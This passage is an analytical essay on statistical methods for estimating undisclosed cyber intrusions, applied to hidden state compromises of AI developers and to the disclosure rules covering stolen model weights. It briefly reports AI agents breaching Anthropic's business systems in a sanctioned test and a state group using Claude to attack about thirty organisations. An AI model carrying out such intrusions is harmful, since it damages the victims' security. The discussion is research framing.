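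### Instruments for crime and for reporting

One way to separate λ from π is to find an instrument, a variable that affects how often intrusions happen but not whether they become known, or the reverse. Bellert and colleagues use both kinds in a preliminary paper, dated January 2026, on cybercrime against companies in the Swiss cantons of St Gallen and Zug. Their data include 1,285 incidents reported to police in St Gallen from 2016 to 2023 and 360 in Zug from 2016 to 2024, most of which involved fraud rather than espionage. They combine these reports with a register averaging about 38,000 companies in St Gallen and 37,000 in Zug, most of which never reported an incident.

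For each company and month, the model is

chance of a recorded incident = Φ(crime score) × Φ(reporting score)

where Φ uses the bell curve to turn any score into a probability. Both scores allow for whether the company reported an incident in the previous year. Otherwise they depend on the following points.

| Score | Points |
|---|---|
| Crime | One each for the pandemic's home-working period, being a retailer, and selling online |
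| Crime, second model | The same, plus one for having at least 50 employees and another for at least 250 |
| Reporting | One each for being a limited company, being listed on a stock exchange, being registered in another canton, months since the EU's NIS rules took effect in May 2018, and months since Switzerland's revised data protection law took effect in September 2023; minus one for an apparent "virtual office" |

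The resulting estimates are hundreds of times the recorded rates.

| Incidents per company per month | St Gallen | Zug |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Estimated, first model | 17.9% | 9.8% |
| Estimated, second model | 10.8% | 2.4% |

The paper's introduction gives ranges of 9.8–17.9% for St Gallen and 2.4–10.8% for Zug, but these are the ranges for the first and second models, respectively. The ranges by canton are 10.8–17.9% for St Gallen and 2.4–9.8% for Zug. All four estimates imply a dark rate above 99%.

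### Whether the Swiss instruments work

The method requires that the crime variables have no effect on reporting and that the reporting variables have no effect on crime. Several variables probably violate this requirement. Larger companies suffer more attacks, but they also have staff to notice and report them. A stock exchange listing may encourage reporting, but it also signals that a company is worth attacking. The variable for the EU rules equals one in every month from May 2018, so any general rise in crime after that date could appear in the model as better reporting.

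The variable for registration in another canton has a more basic fault. The data include companies from other cantons only if they reported an incident, so every company that never reported is registered locally. The variable therefore predicts reporting because of how the researchers assembled the data. This fault matters a great deal because companies from other cantons account for 74% of the incidents in St Gallen and 40% of those in Zug.

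Two other models in the paper's appendix omit this variable. Without it, the estimated monthly rate in Zug falls to between about 0.01% and 0.04% for most companies, close to the recorded 0.01%. One of these models otherwise matches the first, and its published coefficients imply a dark rate in Zug of roughly 40% to 70%. Including this one questionable variable therefore raises the estimated dark rate from about half to above 99%.

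Bellert and colleagues also tested whether each instrument affected the wrong factor. Seven of their eight tests indicated that it did, with statistics between 29 and 145 against a threshold of 6.63, so they advise caution about the estimates. The method performed well on a million simulated observations, estimating a crime rate of 72.7% when the true rate was 72.1%. But the simulated instruments were valid by design, and about 60% of the simulated observations had a recorded incident, compared with at most 0.03% of the real ones.

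Even perfect instruments would leave a difficulty. This invented example assumes that being a retailer affects only crime and being listed affects only reporting.

| Company | Recorded | Explanation A: crime × reporting | Explanation B: crime × reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted, not a retailer | 0.01% | 10% × 0.1% | 1% × 1% |
| Unlisted retailer | 0.02% | 20% × 0.1% | 2% × 1% |
| Listed, not a retailer | 0.03% | 10% × 0.3% | 1% × 3% |
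| Listed retailer | 0.06% | 20% × 0.3% | 2% × 3% |

The data show that retailers suffer twice as much crime and that listed companies are three times as likely to report it. The instruments identify only these ratios, so two explanations fit the data perfectly even though one has ten times as much crime as the other. To estimate the level of crime, Bellert and colleagues rely on the bell curve, under which an extra point raises a small probability by a larger proportion than it raises a large one. Nothing in the data shows that crime or reporting follows that curve.

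The estimated rates are also hard to believe as rates of successful attack. If 17.9% of companies in St Gallen suffered an incident each month and the months were independent, about 91% would suffer at least one within a year, although most companies there have a single employee. The first model's coefficients imply that an online retailer in St Gallen had a 79% chance of an incident in each month of the home-working period. That rate might be plausible for attempted fraud, such as a fake invoice, but hardly for intrusions. Police in the two cantons support the findings with unpublished questionnaires.

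The Swiss study is therefore weak evidence for a dark rate above 99%, and it provides little information about espionage. Its approach could still help measure changes in the probability of disclosure. The comparison of listed and private companies suggested earlier for the SEC's 2023 rule uses the same logic, because the rule probably gave spies little reason to change targets. With enough cases, the comparison might show that the probability had doubled among listed companies, but not whether it had risen from 2% to 4% or from 20% to 40%.

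To find the level, researchers would need at least one group where they already know the probability that a case is revealed. Bellert and colleagues cite a 1998 study by the economist Steven Levitt that used murder this way, assuming that police record nearly every case. A comparable group for espionage might be companies whose networks a government inspects thoroughly before publishing the results, but no such group seems to exist.

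### Prior distributions

Another way out is to state in advance which values of λ and π are plausible. A prior distribution expresses that judgement as probabilities, which the data then update. For λ the convenient choice is a gamma distribution, written Gamma(*a*, *b*), whose average is *a* ÷ *b*. It is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* intrusions in *b* firm-years of perfect observation. If π is known and *x* cases become public in *E* firm-years, the update is

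Gamma(*a*, *b*) becomes Gamma(*a* + *x*, *b* + π*E*)

The public cases add to the count of intrusions already seen. Each new firm-year counts as only a fraction π of a perfectly observed firm-year, because most intrusions in it would stay hidden.

Suppose the prior for the intrusion rate is Gamma(2, 20), an average of one intrusion per firm every ten years, and six intrusions become public in 1,000 firm-years. If π, the chance that an intrusion becomes public, is 10%, the posterior is Gamma(8, 120), with a mean of 0.067 intrusions per firm-year. That implies about 67 intrusions in 1,000 firm-years, of which 90%, or 60, should be hidden. Adding the six public cases gives an estimated total of 66.

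When π is also uncertain, each possible value gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the count:

new weight ∝ old weight × (π*E*)^*x* ÷ (*b* + π*E*)^(*a* + *x*)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". The table starts with three equally likely values of π.

| π | Distribution of λ | Estimated total | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Gamma(8, 50) | 161 | 33% | 38% |
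| 10% | Gamma(8, 120) | 66 | 33% | 48% |
| 30% | Gamma(8, 320) | 24 | 33% | 14% |

The weighted average total is 97. The six cases change the weights on the values of π only through the prior for λ. Under a prior that makes intrusions ten times rarer, such as Gamma(2, 200), the same cases would give 92% of the weight to a π of 30%, and the average total would fall to about 18.

More data would not settle the disagreement. With 600 public cases in 100,000 firm-years, the weights under the original prior would be 35%, 52% and 13%, almost the same as with six cases. Both people would agree that λπ is very close to 0.006 but still disagree about the separate values of λ and π.

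Bradshaw and Blei cite a 1998 result by Moreno and Giron showing that priors favouring no particular value fail. If all values of π are equally likely and λ has one of the standard uninformative priors, the expected number of hidden events is infinite. As with the multipliers earlier, π can be so close to zero that the possible totals have no finite average.

### A tested example from American campuses

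Bradshaw and Blei used informative priors to analyze sexual assaults reported at 1,973 US colleges between 2014 and 2019. Reports rose by nearly 50% from 2014 to 2018 while the number of students barely changed. Either assaults had become more common or students had become more willing to report them.

The priors came from a national survey that asks people about crimes whether or not they told the police. They centred on a reporting probability of 22% and 4.1 assaults a year per 1,000 students, with wide ranges around both. The model allowed both to vary with college characteristics such as size. The estimated reporting rate rose from 17.3% in 2014 to 24.2% in 2018, while the estimated number of assaults stayed between 2.6 and 2.8 per 1,000 students, with no clear trend. Most of the increase in reported assaults therefore probably came from a higher reporting rate.

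The estimates for individual colleges show that a raw count of reports may be a poor guide to how many incidents occurred. Randolph College, with four reports in 2019, had an estimated reporting rate of 53%, while the University of South Carolina's Columbia campus, with five, had an estimated rate of 14%.

To check the model, Bradshaw and Blei set aside about a fifth of the records and predicted them from the rest. Of those set aside, 42.1% showed no reports, within the predicted range of 38% to 44%. This supports the model's predictions of reported cases, but it cannot show whether the model correctly separates how often assaults happen from how often they are reported, because any two rates with the same product would predict the same reports.

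They also repeated the analysis assuming that the survey had overstated reporting by up to a factor of four. The estimated number of assaults rose as the assumed reporting rate fell, but increased reporting remained the likelier explanation of the trend. When they simulated reports that tended to occur together, the model overestimated the true number of assaults.

No equivalent survey exists for espionage, so a prior for π would have to come from victim cohorts, such as the Cloud Hopper victims, or from expert judgement. Neither covers undiscovered campaigns well. Estimates should therefore show results under several priors, including at least one that a sceptic would accept.

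### Bounds

Researchers who cannot agree on a prior may still agree on limits. If π lies between a lowest and a highest plausible value, then, leaving chance aside,

public count ÷ highest π ≤ total ≤ public count ÷ lowest π

If six cases are public and the share of intrusions that become public, π, is between 2% and 20%, the total is between 30 and 300. Chance widens this range because a count of six is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an expected count of 2.2 to 13.1 public cases. The expected total could therefore be between 11 and about 650.

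Without any assumption about π, the limits are nearly useless. If six of 1,000 companies are known victims, the true number is between six and 1,000. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), which concerns HIV prevalence in Malawi, notes that the statistician William Cochran made this objection to worst-case limits in 1953. The paper narrows the limits by separating the reasons why results are missing.

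The same approach could work in a confidential inspection of company networks. Suppose inspectors examine 600 of 1,000 companies and find spies in 30. Another 300 miss their inspection because of scheduling problems, and 100 refuse. Anywhere from none to all of the 400 uninspected companies could have spies, so the total lies between 30 and 430. If scheduling has nothing to do with espionage, about 15 of the 300 should have spies too, and the range narrows to between 45 and 145. The remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 refusals, since a company might refuse because it knows what the inspectors would find.

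Another kind of assumption concerns who gets examined. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) uses limits on how selective and accurate early COVID-19 testing was to derive limits on the number of infections. Companies, like patients, are more likely to seek an examination when they suspect a problem. Suppose investigators examine 50 of 1,000 companies and find intrusions in ten. If the other 950 are no more likely to be victims, at most 20% of all companies, or 200, are victims. If investigators might miss up to half of the intrusions, the upper limit doubles to 400.

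The assumption about who gets examined could fail for espionage, because small companies with no security staff may be easy targets that seldom call an investigator. Limits are also hard to use for anyone who needs a single number, such as an agency setting a budget. According to the COVID-19 study, such a decision needs an additional rule, such as planning for the worst case. Still, limits can rule out extreme claims, and in that study they contradicted some of the bolder speculation about infections even at the time.

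### Correcting for late reports

Some hidden cases are only late, and past delays can help estimate how many. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, use the formula

corrected count = reported count ÷ *F*(age)

where *F*(age) is the share of incidents that become public by the time they reach a given age. If 40% surface within a year, six public cases from a year ago imply 15 in the end.

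A recent incident can appear in the data only if it surfaced quickly, so a simple average of known delays is too short. Sangari and Dallal therefore estimate *F* by starting with the oldest incidents, which have had time to surface even after long delays, and working towards the recent ones. Their correction turned an apparent fall in recent incidents into a rise. Its predictions of how counts would grow over the following year were too low for recent months in one test and generally too high in another.

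Such errors occur partly because delays change. In California, Avanzi and colleagues found that the average delay for breaches affecting more than 500 residents grew from 2.8 quarters in early 2012 to 3.4 quarters in late 2021. A model that assumed the old delays would have underestimated the number of recent breaches. Their correction, like Sangari and Dallal's, turned an apparent fall after 2020 into a rise.

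Like the nowcast by Xu and colleagues, these corrections recover only cases that will eventually surface. The revelation probability at a given age is really a product:

π(age) = chance of ever becoming public × *F*(age)

Past delays provide information about *F* but not about the first factor. This is explicit in the model that Avanzi and colleagues use, where the reporting shares for successive quarters must add up to 100%, leaving no share for breaches that nobody ever reports.

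Suppose spies compromise 200 companies, and 12 of these cases will eventually become public, including six that already have. A perfect correction for delay would raise the count from six to 12 and leave 188 cases hidden. If spies had compromised only 20 companies, and the same 12 cases surfaced at the same speed, the data and the correction would be identical, but only eight cases would stay hidden.

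For espionage, even the late cases are hard to estimate. The theft from Alcoa took almost six years to become public, and others may take longer. A direct estimate of *F* assigns zero probability to delays longer than the longest in the data. Sangari and Dallal fitted a curve that extends further, but they penalized delays beyond ten years. If some espionage cases surface only after 15 years, when a government opens its files or a spy defects, a database covering ten years would contain none of them.

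## How many compromises of AI developers may be hidden

A handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, and very few intrusions into these companies are public, so any estimate of the hidden cases rests mostly on assumptions. If the question is precise, an estimate can still show how much each assumption affects the result.

### Which companies, which years and which event

Adding Google and Microsoft to a list of firms whose main business is AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, can raise the number of known state compromises from zero to one. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that Russian state hackers had stolen emails from the company, though they did not necessarily compromise the employees who develop AI.

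A count that starts in 2023 also leaves out the theft of intellectual property that Google detected in December 2009, years before it had a large language model.

The event being counted could be a foothold, theft of research or theft of model weights. A foothold is any compromise, even if the intruder sees only a calendar. Theft of research means copying designs, methods or internal discussions of them. Theft of model weights means copying the numbers set during a model's training, which lets the thief run the model without the developer's permission. Every outsider who steals weights must first gain a foothold, but most footholds probably don't bring the intruder close to the weights.

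Misuse of an AI developer's product is not a compromise of the developer, and neither is a security flaw on its own. The Chinese group that used Claude to attack about thirty organisations in 2025 did not need to break into Anthropic to do so. In July 2024 an engineer showed that ChatGPT's Mac app stored users' conversations unencrypted (Fortune, 2024), but this is evidence only of what an intruder on a user's computer could have read.

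Theft by insiders needs a separate count. An employee who copies files may have been authorised to open them, in which case there is no unauthorised access to detect. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, includes industrial spies who have infiltrated a company among its "insider threats". A state could therefore steal a developer's research through an insider without adding to the number of intrusions, hidden or public.

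### The public record

No official register lists intrusions at AI developers, so anyone counting them has to rely on news reports and companies' statements, and will miss some. Three cases show how differently these intrusions can become public.

| Case | What the intruder reached | How it became public | Was a state involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of AI designs | The New York Times, about 15 months after staff heard | Executives believed not |
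| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Emails of executives, security and legal staff | The company's own notice, a week after detection | Yes, Russia |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Business records and internal chats | The testers' report and the press | No, a researchers' test |

In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest technology. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024) recounts that executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. They decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

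This was a theft of research, and the company kept it secret for the same reason that earlier thefts of designs were kept secret. I do not count it as a state compromise because, according to Verdict, executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If they were wrong, the case would belong in the count, but their belief is hard to assess. Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* reports that the company did not tell the FBI either, so it missed the chance to have an agency compare the intruder's traces with those of known spies.

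*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, used AI agents in a test to reach Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. A fuller account in Chinese, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), draws on The Washington Post. The agents exploited flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. They reached meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and conversations about advanced models on the workplace messaging service Slack.

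Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, and it told federal officials. It said the researchers had not reached customers' conversations with its models or the model weights. They had also spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the commercial tools. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers for finding flaws, though Anthropic accused it of breaking some of the programme's rules.

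Counting such a test with the spies' intrusions would distort estimates of how often intrusions happen and how likely they are to be disclosed. Testers choose when to attack and usually want to publish, whereas spies want to hide their intrusions from both the victim and the public. The test still shows that an outsider could read staff discussions of advanced models without defeating the defences around the models.

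These cases include one known state foothold if Microsoft counts as an AI developer, and none otherwise. None of them involved a known theft of weights.

### What the new AI laws require

Three sets of rules now oblige developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents. Their treatment of stolen weights differs sharply.

| Rule | In force | Must a developer report stolen weights if nobody is hurt? | Deadline | Recipient |
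|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | No | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | No | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | EU enforcement since August 2026 | Yes, if the breach is serious | 5 days | The EU's AI Office |

California's law requires a report of a "critical safety incident", but unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their removal, qualifies only if it "results in death or bodily injury" (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law would not require a report if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and studied them in its own laboratory.

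Developers must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can mean more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must come from something the model itself does, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. A hacker copying a file does not meet this condition, however valuable the file is. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to earlier drafts narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

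The law's section on whistleblowers defines such incidents more broadly, to include weight theft that results in damage to, or loss of, property (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*). This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. It does not require the company to report the theft, and employees' disclosures are protected only if they concern a danger to public safety or a breach of the law.

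New York's original rule was wider. The first version of the RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate's website, counted theft of weights and unauthorised access to them as safety incidents if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how the governor reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace all of it with California's text. The compromise used much of California's wording, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same condition of death or bodily injury. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has.

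California and New York both exempt developers' reports from their public records laws. California must publish anonymised totals each year, and the first are due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's annual reports start in 2028. A zero for weight theft in either state's annual report would be weak evidence that nobody had stolen any weights, because developers need not report a theft that injured no one.

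The EU's code covers more, defining exfiltration as access to weights "or associated assets", or their transfer out of secure storage, by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights, within five days. The Future of Life Institute (2025) adds that they must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

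The European Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed the code. It gained the power to enforce the underlying obligations on 2 August 2026. A developer that has not signed might dispute whether a quiet theft is reportable, because *Recital 115*, part of the explanatory text of the EU's AI Act, refers to serious incidents caused by a model's development or use and mentions theft separately, under cybersecurity.

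Even if every developer followed the code perfectly, the public count might not rise, because the reports go to regulators. The Commission has also said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make developers more willing to report, but only in confidence.

None of these rules would clearly have required OpenAI to report its 2023 intrusion. The hacker took staff messages but no model weights, so the American laws would not apply. The messages might count as "associated assets" under the EU code, but that would stretch the phrase.

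### When a developer lists its shares

Most private companies are exempt from Item 1.05, but that exemption is becoming less important for AI developers. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, the document a company files to go public. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that three American companies might go public that year at valuations above $1 trillion, and ranked Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

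Anthropic's public filing followed on 26 October. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages describe risks. Anthropic warns that models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could "increase the likelihood of safety incidents". It also addresses how a serious incident involving any developer's AI could affect the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

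These passages concern what AI systems might do, or what people might do with them, so they are not evidence for or against past thefts from Anthropic. A warning that something could happen doesn't show whether it already has. But a developer that knows of a serious theft takes a legal risk if it files only a general warning, as the penalty against Unisys showed.

Once listed, a developer must comply with the SEC's 2023 rule, but even a costly theft may be immaterial to a very large company. A $1 billion theft would cost a company worth $1 trillion only 0.1% of its value. If the developer belongs to a larger group, as xAI does, the relevant shareholders are those of the whole group, so the same theft is even less likely to be material.

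Theft of model weights could be an exception, because a frontier model fits the SEC's phrase "crown jewels" better than almost anything else a company owns. Being publicly listed should therefore make a developer more likely to disclose stolen weights, and have a smaller effect on whether it discloses intrusions into email or payroll systems.

### An estimate from one public case

The following estimate concerns state footholds. Each input is an assumption chosen to illustrate the method.

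| Input | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20 firm-years | Five developers over four years |
| Public state compromises | 1 | Microsoft, if it is one of the five |
| Detection probability | 30–80% | A guess |
| Disclosure probability | 5–30% | Loosely, the victims of earlier campaigns |

The range for disclosure draws on groups such as the Cloud Hopper victims, whose disclosure rate of at most 8% already includes victims who never knew they had been compromised. Multiplying that rate by a detection probability counts undetected intrusions twice, which is one reason to let the range extend well above 8%. Another is that AI developers attract more press attention than most companies, and their employees can talk to reporters, as the OpenAI case suggests.

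Dividing one public case by the product of the two probabilities gives these totals.

| | 5% of detected cases become public | 30% become public |
|---|---|---|
| **30% detected** | 67 | 11 |
| **80% detected** | 25 | 4 |

The total ranges from about 4 to about 67 intrusions, across at most five victim companies. The lower figure works out to about one compromise per developer every five years, and the upper to more than three per developer every year.

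Raising the assumed probability of detection from 30% to 80% divides the estimated total by 2.7, while raising that of disclosure from 5% to 30% divides it by six. Disclosure matters more only because its range is proportionally wider, since doubling either probability would halve the total. Researchers would therefore reduce the uncertainty most by studying the probability whose range they can narrow by the larger factor.

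Chance contributes more uncertainty than detection and disclosure combined, so better knowledge of those two would leave most of the uncertainty in place. At 95% confidence, a count of one is consistent with an expected count from 0.025 to 5.6. If developers detect 50% of compromises and 12% of those become public, the revelation probability is 6% and the simple estimate is 17 compromises. Allowing for chance, the expected total could be from below one to about 93.

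The calculation also treats intrusions as independent, but developers share suppliers, and Cathedral got in through software that other companies use. A spy who found the same flaws could have broken into several developers in a week, and one announcement by the software's maker might have revealed all of those intrusions.

Listing complicates the sum because it changes the disclosure probability partway through the period. The remedy is to weight each group of firm-years by its own revelation probability:

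intrusions per firm-year = public cases ÷ (*π*₁*E*₁ + *π*₂*E*₂)

Suppose the five developers spend four years as private companies, with a revelation probability of 6%, and two more as listed companies, with 12%. The bracket is 0.06 × 20 + 0.12 × 10, or 2.4. One public case then implies 0.42 intrusions per firm-year, or about 12.5 over all 30 firm-years. The total would be about 17 if the probability were 6% throughout and about eight if it were 12%.

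### The same estimate with no public case

If Microsoft does not belong on the list, the public count is zero and the division gives zero. The Gamma–Poisson update avoids that result by combining the count with a prior distribution. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which is designed to give the same answer whether the unknown is expressed as intrusions per year or years per intrusion. For the rate of a Poisson process, this prior is Gamma(½, 0), which has the same effect as adding half an intrusion to the count and no time to the observation period.

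With no public case in 20 firm-years and a revelation probability of 10%, the update is

Gamma(½, 0) becomes Gamma(½ + 0, 0 + 0.1 × 20) = Gamma(½, 2)

The mean is ½ ÷ 2, or 0.25 intrusions per firm-year, which makes five in 20 firm-years. Strictly, the mean number hidden in the years already observed is 4.5, because one in ten should have become public and none did. The distribution is very lopsided, with a 32% chance that no compromise took place and about a 5% chance that more than 18 did.

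The number of firm-years cancels out of the total, leaving a simple rule:

mean total = (public cases + ½) ÷ revelation probability

| Revelation probability | No public case | One public case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 33 | 100 |
| 6% | 8 | 25 |
| 10% | 5 | 15 |
| 24% | 2 | 6 |

Adding one case triples the answer in every row, so the decision about Microsoft matters more here than a doubling of the detection probability. The prior also matters, because treating all intrusion rates as equally likely at first would replace the half with one and raise the mean from five to ten without any new evidence. The figure of five shows that several compromises could be hidden even when none are on record, but it is not evidence that any occurred.

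### Footholds and stolen weights

These totals count footholds, not thefts of weights. An intruder who reads a sales database has a foothold but must cross further defences to reach the weights. If one foothold in 20 led to the weights, 4 to 67 footholds would imply 0.2 to 3.4 thefts of weights. The one-in-20 rate is also an assumption, and there are no public cases from which to measure it.

The chance that a theft is revealed probably differs too. A large model's weights fill very large files, so copying them should be easier to notice than reading a few messages. A developer would also find it harder to call the loss trivial. But a spy who can reach the weights is likely to be unusually skilled, and a state that has them gains little by revealing it.

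Suppose 18 footholds end without a theft of weights and each has a 5% chance of becoming public, while two end in a theft of weights and each has a 50% chance. On average, 0.9 of the first group and one of the second become public. That is 1.9 out of 20, or 9.5%, so the overall multiplier is about 10.5. Applying it to the one public theft of weights would give an estimate of ten or eleven thefts when there were two.

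With separate rates and no publicly known theft of weights, the Jeffreys rule gives a mean of one theft if the probability of revelation is 50% and five if it is 10%. Nobody has measured that probability, so both figures mostly reflect the value assumed for it.

### What "no evidence of access" establishes

After an intrusion, companies often say that they have found no sign that anyone reached their most valuable data. How much this shows depends on the search. Let *P* be the chance of access before the search, and *s* the chance that the search would have found signs of it if it had happened. After a search that finds nothing,

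chance of access = *P* × (1 − *s*) ÷ [*P* × (1 − *s*) + 1 − *P*]

The next table starts from a 20% chance of access.

| The search | *s* | Chance of access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs, careful search | 90% | 2% |
| Half the signs would have survived | 50% | 11% |
| Logs cover three months of a year | 22.5% | 16% |
| No relevant logs | 0% | 20% |

The row on three months of logs assumes that a flaw was open for a year, that an intruder was equally likely to have used it in any month, and that the search would detect any access within the logs 90% of the time. A company in that position could truthfully announce that it had found no evidence of access, but this would lower the chance of access only from 20% to 16%. If it had kept no logs, it could truthfully announce the same thing, and the chance would remain 20%.

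Anthropic said it had found nobody other than Cathedral using the flaws. Several facts suggest that its search could have found other users. Its monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before the researchers reported it, and Anthropic cut off their access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of not fully disclosing what it had done inside the systems, and such an accusation would normally rest on records. But the monitoring may have missed the rest of Cathedral's activity. A spy would probably also work more slowly than testers in a hurry, and some of the relevant logs may belong to the maker of the commercial software.

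The statement about OpenAI is weaker. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that no training data, algorithms, results or customer data "is believed to have been exposed", but does not explain the basis for that belief. The executives' view that the hacker had no government ties is also hard to assess, because a foreign service using a hired hacker would try to leave the same impression.

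A company could make such statements far more informative by saying which systems the logs covered, how far back they went, who searched them and whether a test intrusion would have shown up. Some of these details could help an attacker, but the period the logs covered and the investigator's name seldom would.

### Opinions about the hidden cases

These cases prompted opinions about how easily someone could break in, not estimates of how often a state has done so. Some OpenAI employees feared that if a private individual could get into the company's systems, so could China, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us*. That inference is reasonable, but it does not show whether China broke in, since a state may be able to enter a company in a given year and not try.

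Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings for The Washington Post. He considered them significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but he called the risk from such software a general problem. Cathedral sells security tools, so it benefits if readers accept its claim of a severe gap between new methods of attack and the defences of America's most sensitive technology companies.

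Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated what its findings meant for national security. Anthropic also has an interest, but its objection has some merit. The agents reached the company's business systems after days of failed attempts on its own software, which is evidence that footholds are much easier to get than weights. Someone persuaded by this could accept the upper estimates for footholds and still think that weight thefts are rare or have never happened.

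### Why overlapping lists do not help yet

Capture–recapture does not require guessing the disclosure probability, but it needs lists with enough names in common. For state compromises of AI developers, two public lists might hold one case each. Chapman's formula would then give a total of one if both lists held the same case (2 × 2 ÷ 2 − 1) and three if the cases differed (2 × 2 ÷ 1 − 1). With lists this short, it can give no other answer, whether the true number is three or 60.

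Lists of victim companies would be no better. With only five developers, each might appear on every list after one well-known intrusion, and the estimate would be five no matter how many times spies had returned. The lists would have to record each intrusion separately, with dates and technical traces that let a researcher match records across lists.

Regulators may eventually hold such lists. California's and New York's annual reports will give only anonymous totals, so an agency with access to the original reports would have to match the incidents. Even then, the lists would overlap almost completely, because the two states define weight theft the same way and a developer that obeys both laws will report the same incident to each. The formula would then give an estimate of hardly any hidden cases, because neither state would have learned of the thefts that the definition leaves out.
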